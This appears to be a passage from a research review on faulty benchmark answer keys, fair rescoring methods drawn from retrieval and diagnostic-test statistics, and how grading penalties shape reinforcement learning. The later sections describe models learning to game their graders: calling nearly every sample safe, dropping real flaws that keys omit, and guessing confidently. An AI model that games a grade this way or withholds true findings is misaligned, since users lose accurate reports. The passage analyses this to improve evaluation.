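How reliable the flags are therefore depends on how common shared mistakes are compared with wrong keys. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong and the models unanimously give the right answer to 40% of those questions, correct flags make up 1.2% of the test. About 93% of all flags are then right if the models also share a mistake on 0.1% of the questions with correct keys, but only 38% are right if they share a mistake on 2% of them. The 12 models in Yue and Vance's study evidently shared few mistakes on MMLU, which is fairly easy for current models. The same approach could be much less reliable on a test near the limit of what the models can do.

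#### Medical answers that were unanimous and wrong

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, show that agreement among a model's answers is much less reliable on harder questions. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer each question eight times. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, the model gave the same answer all eight times for 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong according to the key. On the expert-level MedXpertQA, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong by the same measure. Some of the keyed answers may themselves be wrong, but that can hardly explain so high a figure. Eight answers from one model are also weaker evidence than answers from eight different models, because a single misconception can produce all eight.

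Wang and colleagues then tried to get the model to change its unanimous answers. The model wrote search queries for evidence against its own answer, a program retrieved matching medical texts, and the model answered eight more times with those texts provided. Across three tests, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had been right. On MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without showing it any texts changed none of the 746 answers.

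An answer that changes under this test is more likely to be wrong, so reviewers could use the test to decide which flags to look at first. But at least 73% of the wrong unanimous answers didn't change, so there is little reason to trust an answer just because it stays the same.

#### Tutoring labels and a shared bias

Many answer keys consist of human judgements, and models can share a bias about those too. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions and classify why a student had gone wrong. The models could choose a reason, such as a slip in the calculation or a gap in understanding, or answer that the excerpt didn't contain enough information. Two researchers had labelled the same excerpts and settled their disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

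The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but only 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the human labels. A majority vote of the three models matched the human labels no better, with a kappa of 0.568.

The models' most common mistake was to choose "gap in understanding", whatever the human label was. In one excerpt, the student got two steps of a division right before the recording became unclear. The humans decided that they couldn't tell what had gone wrong, but all three models chose "gap in understanding". Using the models' unanimous votes to correct the human labels would have replaced a sensible label with an unsupported one.

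The human labels aren't certain either. The two researchers' kappa was only 0.588 before they discussed their disagreements, and they had deliberately included many excerpts hard to classify. When experts disagree this much, a conflict between the models and the key may mean the categories are unclear.

### Reviewing the disputed keys

Knowing that 12 models prefer another answer can influence a reviewer's verdict. A reviewer given a list of suspicious questions may also expect all of them to be faulty. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a design that reduces both problems.

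*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 107 of the questions, none of the models gave the key's answer, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same alternative. For example, all 12 models answered "no" when asked whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of how stroke patients fare in the longer term, where the key has "yes".

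Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of these 107 questions and of 445 others on which the four best models disagreed. It objected to 125 keys:

| Questions | Reviewed | Key judged wrong, outdated or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| Best four models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |

Opus flagged no problems with the other 385 keys in the second group, so it wasn't rejecting every key. Removing all 125 questions didn't change the order of the 12 models.

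The results also show why unanimous failure is a poor substitute for review. A search limited to questions that every model missed would not have found almost half of the doubtful keys, because the best models had disagreed on those questions. The reviewer also accepted the key for at least 29 of the 94 questions on which eight or more models had agreed on another answer. Agreement among models was therefore a much less reliable sign of a wrong key than in Yue and Vance's study, but the 12 models here included several small ones, and only eight had to agree.

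No clinician checked Opus's verdicts. None of the 12 tested models came from Anthropic, so Opus wasn't judging disputes that involved its own company's models. It could still make the same mistakes as the tested models, as models from different companies often do. The 125 keys are therefore a list for clinicians to check. Instead of reading all 125, they could check a random sample mixed with keys that Opus had accepted, to estimate how often it objected to a correct key and how often it accepted a wrong one.

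## Judging unlisted results and rescoring without bias

When reviewers confirm that a result missing from the answer key is correct, evaluators still have to decide which other results to check and whose scores to change. Researchers who test search engines have dealt with this problem for decades, and medical researchers have debated for almost as long whether it is fair to recheck only the disagreements.

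### Pooling the results of many systems

Buckley and Voorhees (2004) report in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* that the average collection in the US government's search-engine comparisons had 50 topics and about 800,000 documents. Judging every document for every topic would have taken 40 million decisions, so the organisers used pooling. For each topic, they combined the top-ranked documents from several dozen search runs, and assessors judged only that set of 1,000 to 2,000 documents. All other documents counted as irrelevant.

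Pooling also suits lists of findings. Evaluators can collect the findings of every system they test, merge the duplicates and have people judge each distinct finding once. They then add each correct finding to the answer key, no matter which system reported it, and credit every system that found it. AACR-Bench used a similar method, with engineers checking comments from six models.

*Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, by Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, points out that pooling is biased against systems that didn't contribute to the pool. Suppose a pooled answer key has ten real flaws, and system C reported eight of them and nothing else. C has a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. But two of the ten flaws are in the key only because C found them. If C had arrived after the pool closed, the key would have had eight flaws and C would have matched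 six, so the same report would have scored 75% on both measures. Evaluators can repeat this calculation for each contributor to estimate how much a newcomer would lose.

In a test of academic search described in *Author-topic profiles for academic search* (2018), 92% of the documents that the systems retrieved had no relevance judgments, and neither did 64% of those in the top ten. Ordinary scoring would have treated all of these unjudged documents as irrelevant.

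### Scoring only the judged results

Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref, short for "binary preference", that ignores unjudged documents. It measures how often a system ranks relevant documents above documents that an assessor has judged irrelevant. For a topic with R known relevant documents:

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

The sum runs over the relevant documents the system retrieved. For each one, n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, capped at R.

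In one example, assessors have found four relevant and four irrelevant documents on a topic. A system returns eight documents in this order: relevant, unjudged, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant. The three relevant documents have zero, one and two irrelevant ones above them, so they contribute 1, 3/4 and 1/2. The system doesn't return the fourth relevant document, which contributes nothing, so bpref is 2.25/4, or 0.56. Ordinary precision is 3/8, or 38%, but would be 75% if all three unjudged documents turned out to be relevant.

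To test the measure, Buckley and Voorhees randomly deleted judgements from three collections and ranked the systems again, using a variant of bpref suited to topics with few relevant documents. The order stayed nearly the same until only a quarter of the judgements remained on one collection, and until about half remained on the noisiest. Rankings by average precision changed after fewer deletions.

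Real gaps in the judgements aren't random, but bpref assumes that a document at a given rank is equally likely to be in the pool whether or not it is relevant. Buckley and Voorhees warned that this assumption might fail for a good system that works in a new way, and they left open whether bpref treats such systems fairly. Researchers still use bpref when judgements are incomplete, as in *Structure-Preserving Graph Contrastive Learning for Mathematical Information Retrieval* (2026), a paper on formula search.

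Most security benchmarks can't use bpref because it needs a ranked list and examples judged to be false, and a typical key lists only real flaws. RealVuln's key is an exception because it also labels safe code. Bpref also ignores unjudged findings, so it gives no credit for discovering real flaws that are missing from the key.

### Turning unjudged results into a range

Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, introduced a measure that keeps track of what nobody has judged. It imagines a reader who looks at the first result and then moves on to each next one with a fixed probability p. If r is 1 for a relevant result and 0 for an irrelevant one:

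score = (1 − p) × (r₁ + r₂p + r₃p² + …)

With p = 0.5, the first result is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. All the later results together are worth another 0.0625. If a system's first four results are relevant, unjudged, relevant and irrelevant, its score is at least 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. The unjudged second result and everything after the fourth add up to 0.3125. This sum is the residual, and the true score lies between 0.625 and 0.9375. Judging the second result alone would remove four-fifths of the uncertainty, so evaluators should check it first.

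The same idea works for unranked findings. If all the matched findings from LLMVD.js were real, its precision in the earlier benchmark test was between 75% and 100%. When two systems' ranges overlap, the answer key alone isn't enough to tell which has the higher precision.

The ends of such a range are usually unlikely, because the unjudged results are seldom all right or all wrong. In *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, Park works out how the score is distributed if every unjudged document has the same chance of being relevant. Park also notes that people ignore this uncertainty when they average scores over many queries. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) compares three treatments of unjudged documents and finds drawbacks in all of them: counting them as irrelevant, deleting them from the ranking,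 and reporting a range. A range represents the uncertainty best, but a wide one doesn't help anyone choose between systems.

### Letting a language model judge the rest

Judging more results narrows the range, and evaluators often give that work to a language model because it is cheap. The best evidence for doing so is the Codex study of 6,442 vulnerability reports, which put the labels' accuracy at 98%. But some agents that Xiong and Zhang tested rejected real vulnerabilities along with the false alarms, and the three models that labelled tutoring sessions shared a bias that majority voting couldn't remove.

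Even an accurate judge can add many false entries to an answer key if most of the unmatched findings are false. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones, and a system has 100 unmatched findings, ten of them real. The judge would accept nine real findings and nine false ones. If the evaluators add all 18 to the key, half of the new entries will be wrong.

If people have measured the judge's error rates on a sample, the evaluators can correct the total:

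real share = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%, which is the correct figure. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, describes several methods of this kind for medical tests with known error rates. The formula improves the estimate of a system's precision but doesn't identify the nine bad entries.

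A judge's error rates may also differ from one system to another. It might accept more false findings from a system that writes persuasively or comes from the same company as the judge. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each system rather than rely on its overall accuracy. They need to be especially careful with hard problems. In TheoPhysEval, for example, a weaker model acting as judge could easily have accepted the experts' faulty solutions as correct.

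### Estimating how much nobody has found

Pooling and adjudication can only deal with findings that somebody has reported. To calculate recall, evaluators also need to know how many flaws everyone missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture-recapture. If two reviewers work independently and find n₁ and n₂ real flaws, with m in common:

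estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a program and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws in the program, there are about 30 in total. The reviewers found 25 between them, so about 5 are still missing.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same things. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* contains an invented example of this. Of 220 people, 51 have a certain condition. A new test detects 44 of them, an older test detects 40, and 39 test positive on both. Both tests miss the same six people, although we would expect only one or two shared misses if the tests' misses were independent. The formula estimates the total as 44 × 40 / 39,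 or about 45, which is the number the two tests detected together, so the estimate leaves out all six.

This can happen even if the reviewers never influence each other, because some flaws are harder to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 20 flaws, and about 16.4 are on both lists. The estimate is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24, although the program has 40.

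Other problems push the estimate up. If one reviewer looks only for memory errors and the other only for missing permission checks, their lists hardly overlap and the formula gives a huge total. The estimate also rises if evaluators miss that two descriptions refer to the same flaw, or if they leave false reports in the lists. They should therefore remove false reports and merge duplicates before applying the formula.

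It helps to combine methods that fail for different reasons. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* uses data from four chlamydia tests. The analysis allows the errors of two tests to be related because both amplify the bacterium's DNA, but it treats the other two as independent. Two language models reading the same code are probably more like the two DNA tests. A model and a fuzzer would make a better pair, though both may miss a broken business rule. If the methods tend to miss the same bugs, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

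### Rechecking only the answers marked wrong

It's natural to start an audit with the answers that a system got "wrong", since those are the ones its developers complain about. But a one-sided audit can raise a score and never lower it. Here is what happens to a system on a test of 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key:

| Key and answer | Questions | Original mark | After a one-sided audit | After a full audit |
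|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key, right answer | 855 | right | right | right |
| Correct key, wrong answer | 95 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Wrong key, right answer | 25 | wrong | right | right |
| Wrong key, answer matches it | 20 | right | right | wrong |
| Wrong key, another wrong answer | 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 1,000 | 87.5% | 90.0% | 88.0% |

The one-sided audit correctly fixes 25 mistakes in the answer key, but the new score is less accurate than the old one. The original errors partly cancelled out, and the audit removed only those that lowered the system's score. The parts of the Yale-led physics audit that covered only failed questions have the same weakness.

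If the key has gaps but no false entries, rechecking only the rejected answers does much less harm, because any answer that properly matches an entry is correct and needs no recheck. The remaining danger is that evaluators read one system's rejected answers more thoroughly than its rivals'. But evaluators seldom know in advance that a key has no false entries.

### The argument over discrepant analysis

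Medical laboratories used the one-sided audit in the 1990s, when it was known as "discrepant analysis". The usual reference test for chlamydia was culture, which means growing the bacterium from a sample. New tests that amplified the bacterium's DNA could detect infections that culture missed, but those detections were counted as false positives when culture was the reference. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that truly detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67%.

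Researchers therefore retested the samples on which the two tests disagreed, corrected the reference results and recalculated the new test's accuracy. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, this raised the specificity of one laboratory's own DNA test from 88.6% to 93.6%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative, and sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is the share of infected people who test positive.

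An FDA example shows how rechecking only the disagreements between two tests can miss errors. In it, 220 people take a new test and an older one. Both tests are positive for 40 people and negative for 171. Five people are positive only on the new test and four only on the older one. These nine people then take a perfect test, which shows that the new test was right about eight of them. After the older test's results are corrected, the new test agrees with them for 219 of the 220 people. But six of the 171 people who tested negative on both tests have the condition, and nobody has retested them.

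| New test | Compared with the older test | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The corrections moved specificity closer to the truth but sensitivity further away. Agreement rose from 95.9% to 99.5%, but FDA points out that this method can't lower it. Even settling the nine cases by coin toss would raise it to about 98% on average.

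Defenders of discrepant analysis were partly right, because the method can be less biased than leaving the reference uncorrected. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* examined the method for chlamydia DNA tests and found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from using uncorrected culture results. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended heavily on whether the culture ever gave a false positive. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the bias usually favours the new test. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that either the corrected or the uncorrected figure can be closer to the truth, depending on where the reference makes its errors. Nobody can tell which case applies by looking only at the disagreements.

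FDA advises against using the corrected figures at all, and some laboratories follow that approach. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, for example, reports an investigation of the disputed samples but leaves the main accuracy figures unchanged. Other laboratories still change the reference. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, the researchers used a third test to settle disagreements about four viruses, then scored both original tests against the majority result, so each test's own result was one of the three that determined the answer it was scored against.

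#### Checking some of the agreements too

Hawkins and colleagues offer a better solution, which is to retest a random sample of the cases where the two tests agree. In their invented example, 3,000 people have taken a new test and an imperfect reference test. A perfect but expensive test then goes to 200 people from each of the four groups:

| Result | People | Infected, out of 200 retested | Estimated infected |
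|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Only the reference positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Both negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test detected 1,710 + 240 = 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 infected people, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Compared with the imperfect reference, its sensitivity appeared to be 90%. Correcting only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. The 95.6% estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points and requires 800 of the expensive tests. Without the results of the cheaper tests, the same precision would require about 1,450 expensive tests.

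Benchmark makers can copy this approach directly. In the 1,000-question example, they could check all 125 rejected answers and a random 200 of the 875 accepted ones. The sample would contain about five answers that match a wrong key, which implies about 22 among all the accepted answers. Removing those would lower the corrected score from 90% to about 88%. The margin of error would be nearly two points, so a larger sample would be worth checking if a ranking depends on the result. They can also sample more heavily where errors are likely, such as accepted answers that most strong models reject, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

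#### When disagreements are enough

Finding out which of two tests is better takes less work than measuring how good each one is. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, recommend using a "fair umpire" to settle the cases where the old and new tests disagree. The umpire can make mistakes but mustn't favour either test. It can also be a later event, such as a patient's response to treatment. In software, it can be the result of running an attack or a developer's decision to fix the reported problem.

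The FDA accepts part of this reasoning. If a reliable test settles the disagreements, the result shows which of the two tests is right more often, but not how much more often it would be right in another population.

The same shortcut works for comparing two AI systems on questions with one answer. If both give the same answer, correcting the key changes both scores equally, so reviewers can find the true gap by checking only the questions on which the answers differ, including those where one system matches the key. If the systems agree on 900 of 1,000 questions, reviewers need to check only 100. Each system's own score may still be wrong, because the answers they share were not checked.

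### A fair way to review disputed results

A review should start from saved outputs and from rules written before anyone knows which system would benefit. The rules need to specify what counts as a correct finding, when two findings are duplicates, and how to handle cases that reviewers can't settle.

The evaluators then pool the unmatched results of every system. If there are too many to read, they should draw a random sample from each system instead of reading all the results from only the system whose developers complained. The samples can be fairly small, but the score has to show the uncertainty. If reviewers check 20 of a system's 80 unmatched findings and five are real, the best guess is that 20 of the 80 are real, but anything from about nine to 38 is plausible.

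The sample should also include results that the grader accepted, and the reviewers shouldn't know which results those are or which system produced each one. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of an AI system that looks for blood clots in lung scans, two readers reviewed only the scans on which the AI and the original report disagreed, and they could see both the AI's output and the report while they decided. Readers who see both may well defer to one or the other, and in a difficult case there is no way to know whether they did.

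Removing the system's name from written findings may not be enough to prevent bias. Language models have recognisable styles, and a long, confident explanation can persuade a reviewer that a flaw exists. Evaluators can put all findings into the same short format, which gives the location, the type and the claimed problem. Reviewers should still be able to look at the code or paper. If they can't decide, the finding counts towards the range instead of for or against the system.

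Adding confirmed findings to the key also makes it depend partly on the systems being scored, since each contributor's discoveries are guaranteed to be in it. The FDA warns against comparing a test with a reference that depends on the test's own results, because that tends to overstate the agreement. Reviewing every system equally keeps a pooled key from favouring one contributor over another, but a later system's unmatched results need the same review before anyone compares its score with the rest.

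### The Dutch puzzles

*The Shared Word*, the Dutch puzzle benchmark, had a puzzle with a correct answer missing from the key, even though its makers had checked by hand that each puzzle had one intended answer. The puzzle asks for a word that means a field of professional knowledge, a term in sport and a set of work duties. The key had "discipline", but two OpenAI models and a human participant answered "vak", which also fits.

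The researchers found this by reading every answer marked wrong from three models and one person. Three of the 28 from GPT-5.6 Sol were valid, compared with three of the 47 from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the person's 79, and none of the 188 from Fietje, a weak Dutch model. The share of valid answers was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system.

They then realised that checking only a few models was unfair to the others. But there were 18,866 different answers marked wrong across all their experiments, too many to read, so they checked another 532 that had each come up at least six times. Only three were valid, and all three were plural or verb forms of the listed word. For example, the key had "graad" (degree), and GPT-4o had answered "graden" (degrees).

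Seven puzzles got a second accepted answer. The researchers rescored every system, so a model got credit for answering "vak" even if nobody had reviewed its answers. The scores changed only slightly, because seven extra answers can add at most 3.5 percentage points on a test of 200 puzzles.

The six-occurrence rule still slightly favors models that repeat their answers. Each model saw every puzzle with the clues in six different orders, so a model that gave the same unusual answer every time could reach the threshold alone, while one that gave a valid answer in only two of the orders would need other models to give it too. About 18,000 answers remain unread, and the low success rate among the 532 doesn't show how many of these rarer answers are valid. A random sample would give a better estimate. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen answers and found none valid, they could be fairly confident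 that no more than about 1% of the rest were valid.

The researchers didn't recheck the answers the grader had accepted. That is reasonable for this benchmark, because people had written or edited every puzzle and checked its intended answer, and the grader accepts only an exact match.

### Publishing the changes and rescoring old systems

A benchmark with a corrected key is a new test, even if it keeps the same name. In the earlier example with systems A and B, adding four real flaws to a key that listed six lowers A's recall from 83% to 50%, although A's report hasn't changed. Comparing A's new score with another system's old one leads to the wrong conclusion, as happens in the public tables that mix the two versions of FrontierMath.

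*bpref bug* (Buckley, November 2005) is a good example of how to handle a correction. It reported that the standard scoring program had been calculating bpref incorrectly. The program compared relevant documents only with the irrelevant ones that a system had retrieved, and ignored those the system had rightly left out. A system that returned one irrelevant document followed by four relevant ones could score 0 when it should have scored 0.5.

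Buckley released a new numbered version of the program and kept the faulty calculation under another name so that people could reproduce old results. He also reran the experiments from the 2004 paper and listed the topics whose scores had changed most. On one topic, the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.32, but the overall rankings of the systems hardly changed. Other researchers could then tell which of their conclusions still held and which numbers they had to recalculate.

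Benchmark makers can number each version of an answer key, list every entry they added, changed or removed, and give the reason for each change. They can also publish each system's score on the old and new versions, and how many of its results reviewers checked. If the questions are secret, they can publish the counts without the content.

If only the answer key or the grader changes, evaluators can rescore an old system's saved outputs in minutes. If the wording of a question changes, they have to run the system again, because its saved answer was to a different question. That may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. The evaluators can then keep its old score on record with the old version number, or compare all systems on only the questions whose wording didn't change.

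## How penalising unlisted findings teaches a system to report less

Evaluators can rescore a system's saved reports after correcting the answer key. But if developers have already trained the system on the faulty grades, the correction doesn't change what it has learned.

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader scores it, and a training program adjusts the system so that outputs with higher grades become more likely. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, use a common version called GRPO to train a model to find security flaws. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each grade with the group's average:

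advantage = (grade − average grade) / standard deviation

Suppose four reports on one program earn 3, 1, 1 and −1 points. The average is 1, so training makes reports like the first more likely and reports like the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Training uses only the grades, so if the last report lost its points for real flaws missing from the answer key, training discourages it just as much as if the system had made them up.

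### When reporting a finding pays

Suppose a matched finding earns 1 point, an unmatched one costs k points, and leaving a finding out earns 0. Let p be the chance that the finding is true and c the coverage of the key. If false findings never match, the chance of a match is pc, so:

expected grade = pc − k(1 − pc)

This is above zero only if pc > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, a finding is worth reporting only if it has more than a 50% chance of matching the key. If the key covers 40% of the true findings, even a finding that is certain to be true has an expected grade of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the system scores higher by leaving it out. More evidence can't raise the expected grade, because p is already 1.

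| Penalty k | Chance of a match needed | Chance of truth needed, complete key | Chance of truth needed, 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | reporting never pays |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | reporting never pays |

Suppose a benchmark awards one point for a finding in the answer key and deducts k points for one that is not. If the key lists a share c of all correct findings, reporting a finding that is certain to be correct raises the expected score only when k is less than c/(1 − c). With 40% coverage, that limit is 0.67. The original human reviews in AACR-Bench covered at most 26% of the issues, so the limit for a key like that would be at most 0.35.

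Developers who use F1 as the grade don't choose a k, but F1 has a similar threshold. One more finding raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. System A in the earlier example has an F1 of 0.91, so its next finding would need a more than 45% chance of matching. F1 is much stricter than the AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy multiplier, which cut the score by only 6% when half of a system's submissions were inaccurate.

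### Which findings disappear first

Coverage is an average, and a key may list nearly all the flaws of one kind and hardly any of another. Here are two invented findings with k = 1:

| Finding | Chance that it is true | Chance that the key lists it if true | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar flaw, moderate evidence | 60% | 90% | +0.08 |
| Unusual flaw, strong evidence | 95% | 10% | −0.81 |

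A system that can tell which flaws human auditors usually list gets the best grade by reporting a flaw of that kind and dropping one that auditors rarely list, even when the second is far more likely to be real. Training makes reports of familiar flaws more common because they score higher, whether or not the system intends to hide anything.

Answer keys probably have this kind of bias. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that people often label the examples that are easier to obtain or more obvious. The system would then learn to leave out the flaws that human auditors tend to miss, which could be the most useful ones for an AI reviewer to report.

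The effect could also spread to other systems. As Zhang and colleagues note in *CodeReviewBench*, code review supplies the grades for training models that write code. If the reviewer has learned to ignore some kinds of flaw, its grades would not discourage the code-writing model from producing them.

### Experiments with bug finders and X-ray reports

Li and colleagues provide direct evidence that penalties can teach a bug finder to report less. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on pairs of C and C++ samples, one with a known flaw and the other with that flaw fixed. In one experiment, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. To be correct on a flawed sample, it had to name the right type of flaw or a closely related one. Its performance fell sharply as it learned to call nearly every sample safe. That answer is right for half the samples, so it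 earns 0 on average. Naming the right type of flaw is much harder, and a wrong guess loses a point.

Gaps in the key may not have caused this, since the model may have been bad at naming types. The penalty wasn't the whole cause either, because training went well in another experiment that also scored answers 1 or −1, but had a judge model check whether the answer explained the cause of the flaw. The share of pairs for which the model found the known flaw in neither sample fell from 80% before reinforcement learning to 69% after training with more detailed grading.

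Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of gaps in the key in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. They had two radiologists re-examine X-rays that already had a doctor's report. At least one radiologist saw an enlarged heart in 32 of the X-rays, but 14 of the original reports for those X-rays hadn't mentioned it. Likewise, 16 of 142 reports had left out fluid around the lungs.

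The researchers then trained a medical model on pairs of reports that differed in one finding. One report mentioned the finding and the other omitted it. If the doctor hadn't mentioned the finding, standard training treated the omission as the better choice. This is not the point system described above, but it also discourages findings that the reference leaves out. To measure the effect, the researchers started with X-rays whose correct labels they knew and deleted some of the true findings at random. The table shows the share of real cases that the trained models reported, with standard training and with a correction for missing labels:

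| Findings deleted | Enlarged heart, standard | Enlarged heart, corrected | Fluid, standard | Fluid, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| 10% | 79% | 79% | 73% | 77% |
| 20% | 75% | 81% | 69% | 76% |
| 30% | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |

With 30% of the findings deleted, standard training made the model miss many more enlarged hearts. The model also raised slightly fewer false alarms, so it had become more reluctant to report the condition. The results for fluid are less regular, and each figure comes from a single training run.

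Another experiment supports the reporting rule by analogy. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to judge solutions to programming contests. When they added a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program, 81% of the programs it accepted on the harder test problems were correct, up from 78%. But it accepted only 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

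None of these experiments varied both the penalty and the coverage of the key. We can calculate the threshold, but we don't know how closely real systems come to follow it.

### Why some penalty is still needed

If there is no penalty for unmatched findings (k = 0), any finding with some chance of matching is worth reporting. A system that makes 1,000 guesses, each with a 1% chance of matching, can expect to score 10 points, but it also leaves about 990 unmatched reports for someone to read.

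The same problem affects questions with one answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can't lower the score, so a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They argue that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently.

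Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, saw a similar effect when they trained a small model to answer medical questions. They graded each answer by the weighted share of checklist items it covered. The answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate. A stronger model preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time. When the researchers included precision in the grade, this rate rose to 68.0%, with about the same coverage of the checklist.

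This is evidence by analogy, since the model was writing advice, not a list of findings. The new grade counts a sentence towards precision only if it is correct and helps with an item on the checklist, so a true and useful sentence about something else lowers the grade.

Limiting length can have the same side effect. *Sphinx* (2026) describes a code reviewer that also trains on checklists. Longer comments tend to satisfy more checklist items, so the developers reduce the grade based on how the comment's length compares with the reference's. If the reference is short because the human reviewer missed something, a more thorough comment could lose points.

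#### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied the trade-off between finding more bugs and reporting ones that don't exist. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one, then rated several critiques of each altered answer. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

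Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the inserted bug, but also more likely to contain invented problems or trivial complaints. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious, and its claims were right more often. But on code whose mistakes people had already noticed, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT. The researchers attribute the lack of thoroughness partly to caution and partly to CriticGPT's smaller training budget.

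The researchers then added a search that compared 28 critiques and gave each one a bonus for every passage it criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing the bonus, but didn't know which setting would be most useful.

Unlike graders working from a fixed key, the contractors in CriticGPT's training could give credit for a problem that nobody had listed. Such problems were common. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with its critique found in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

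### Leaving unjudged findings ungraded

One remedy is to penalise only findings that somebody has shown to be false. In *VULPO* (2025), a bug finder loses a point if it misses the known flaw or reports that flaw in code where developers have already fixed it. In their evaluation, Li and colleagues don't count reports of other flaws in the fixed code as false, because nobody knows whether the code contains any. They acknowledge that this makes their precision figure an upper bound.

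In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) tested a similar idea in supervised training, where a model learns from labelled examples. The model marks names, addresses and other personal details in text. Some of its training labels came from a language model that had missed many such details. Ignoring the unmarked words during training, instead of treating them as non-personal, raised recall by 2.8 percentage points and lowered precision by 0.3 points.

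The harm was small there because the model also had fully labelled examples, which taught it what to leave unmarked. A bug finder that never loses points for an unlisted finding has little incentive to limit what it reports. Developers can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the unmatched findings and grading only those. A false finding still lowers the expected score, while a well-supported one raises it, even if the finding is missing from the key. But training produces so many reports that checking even a small sample could take a lot of expert time.

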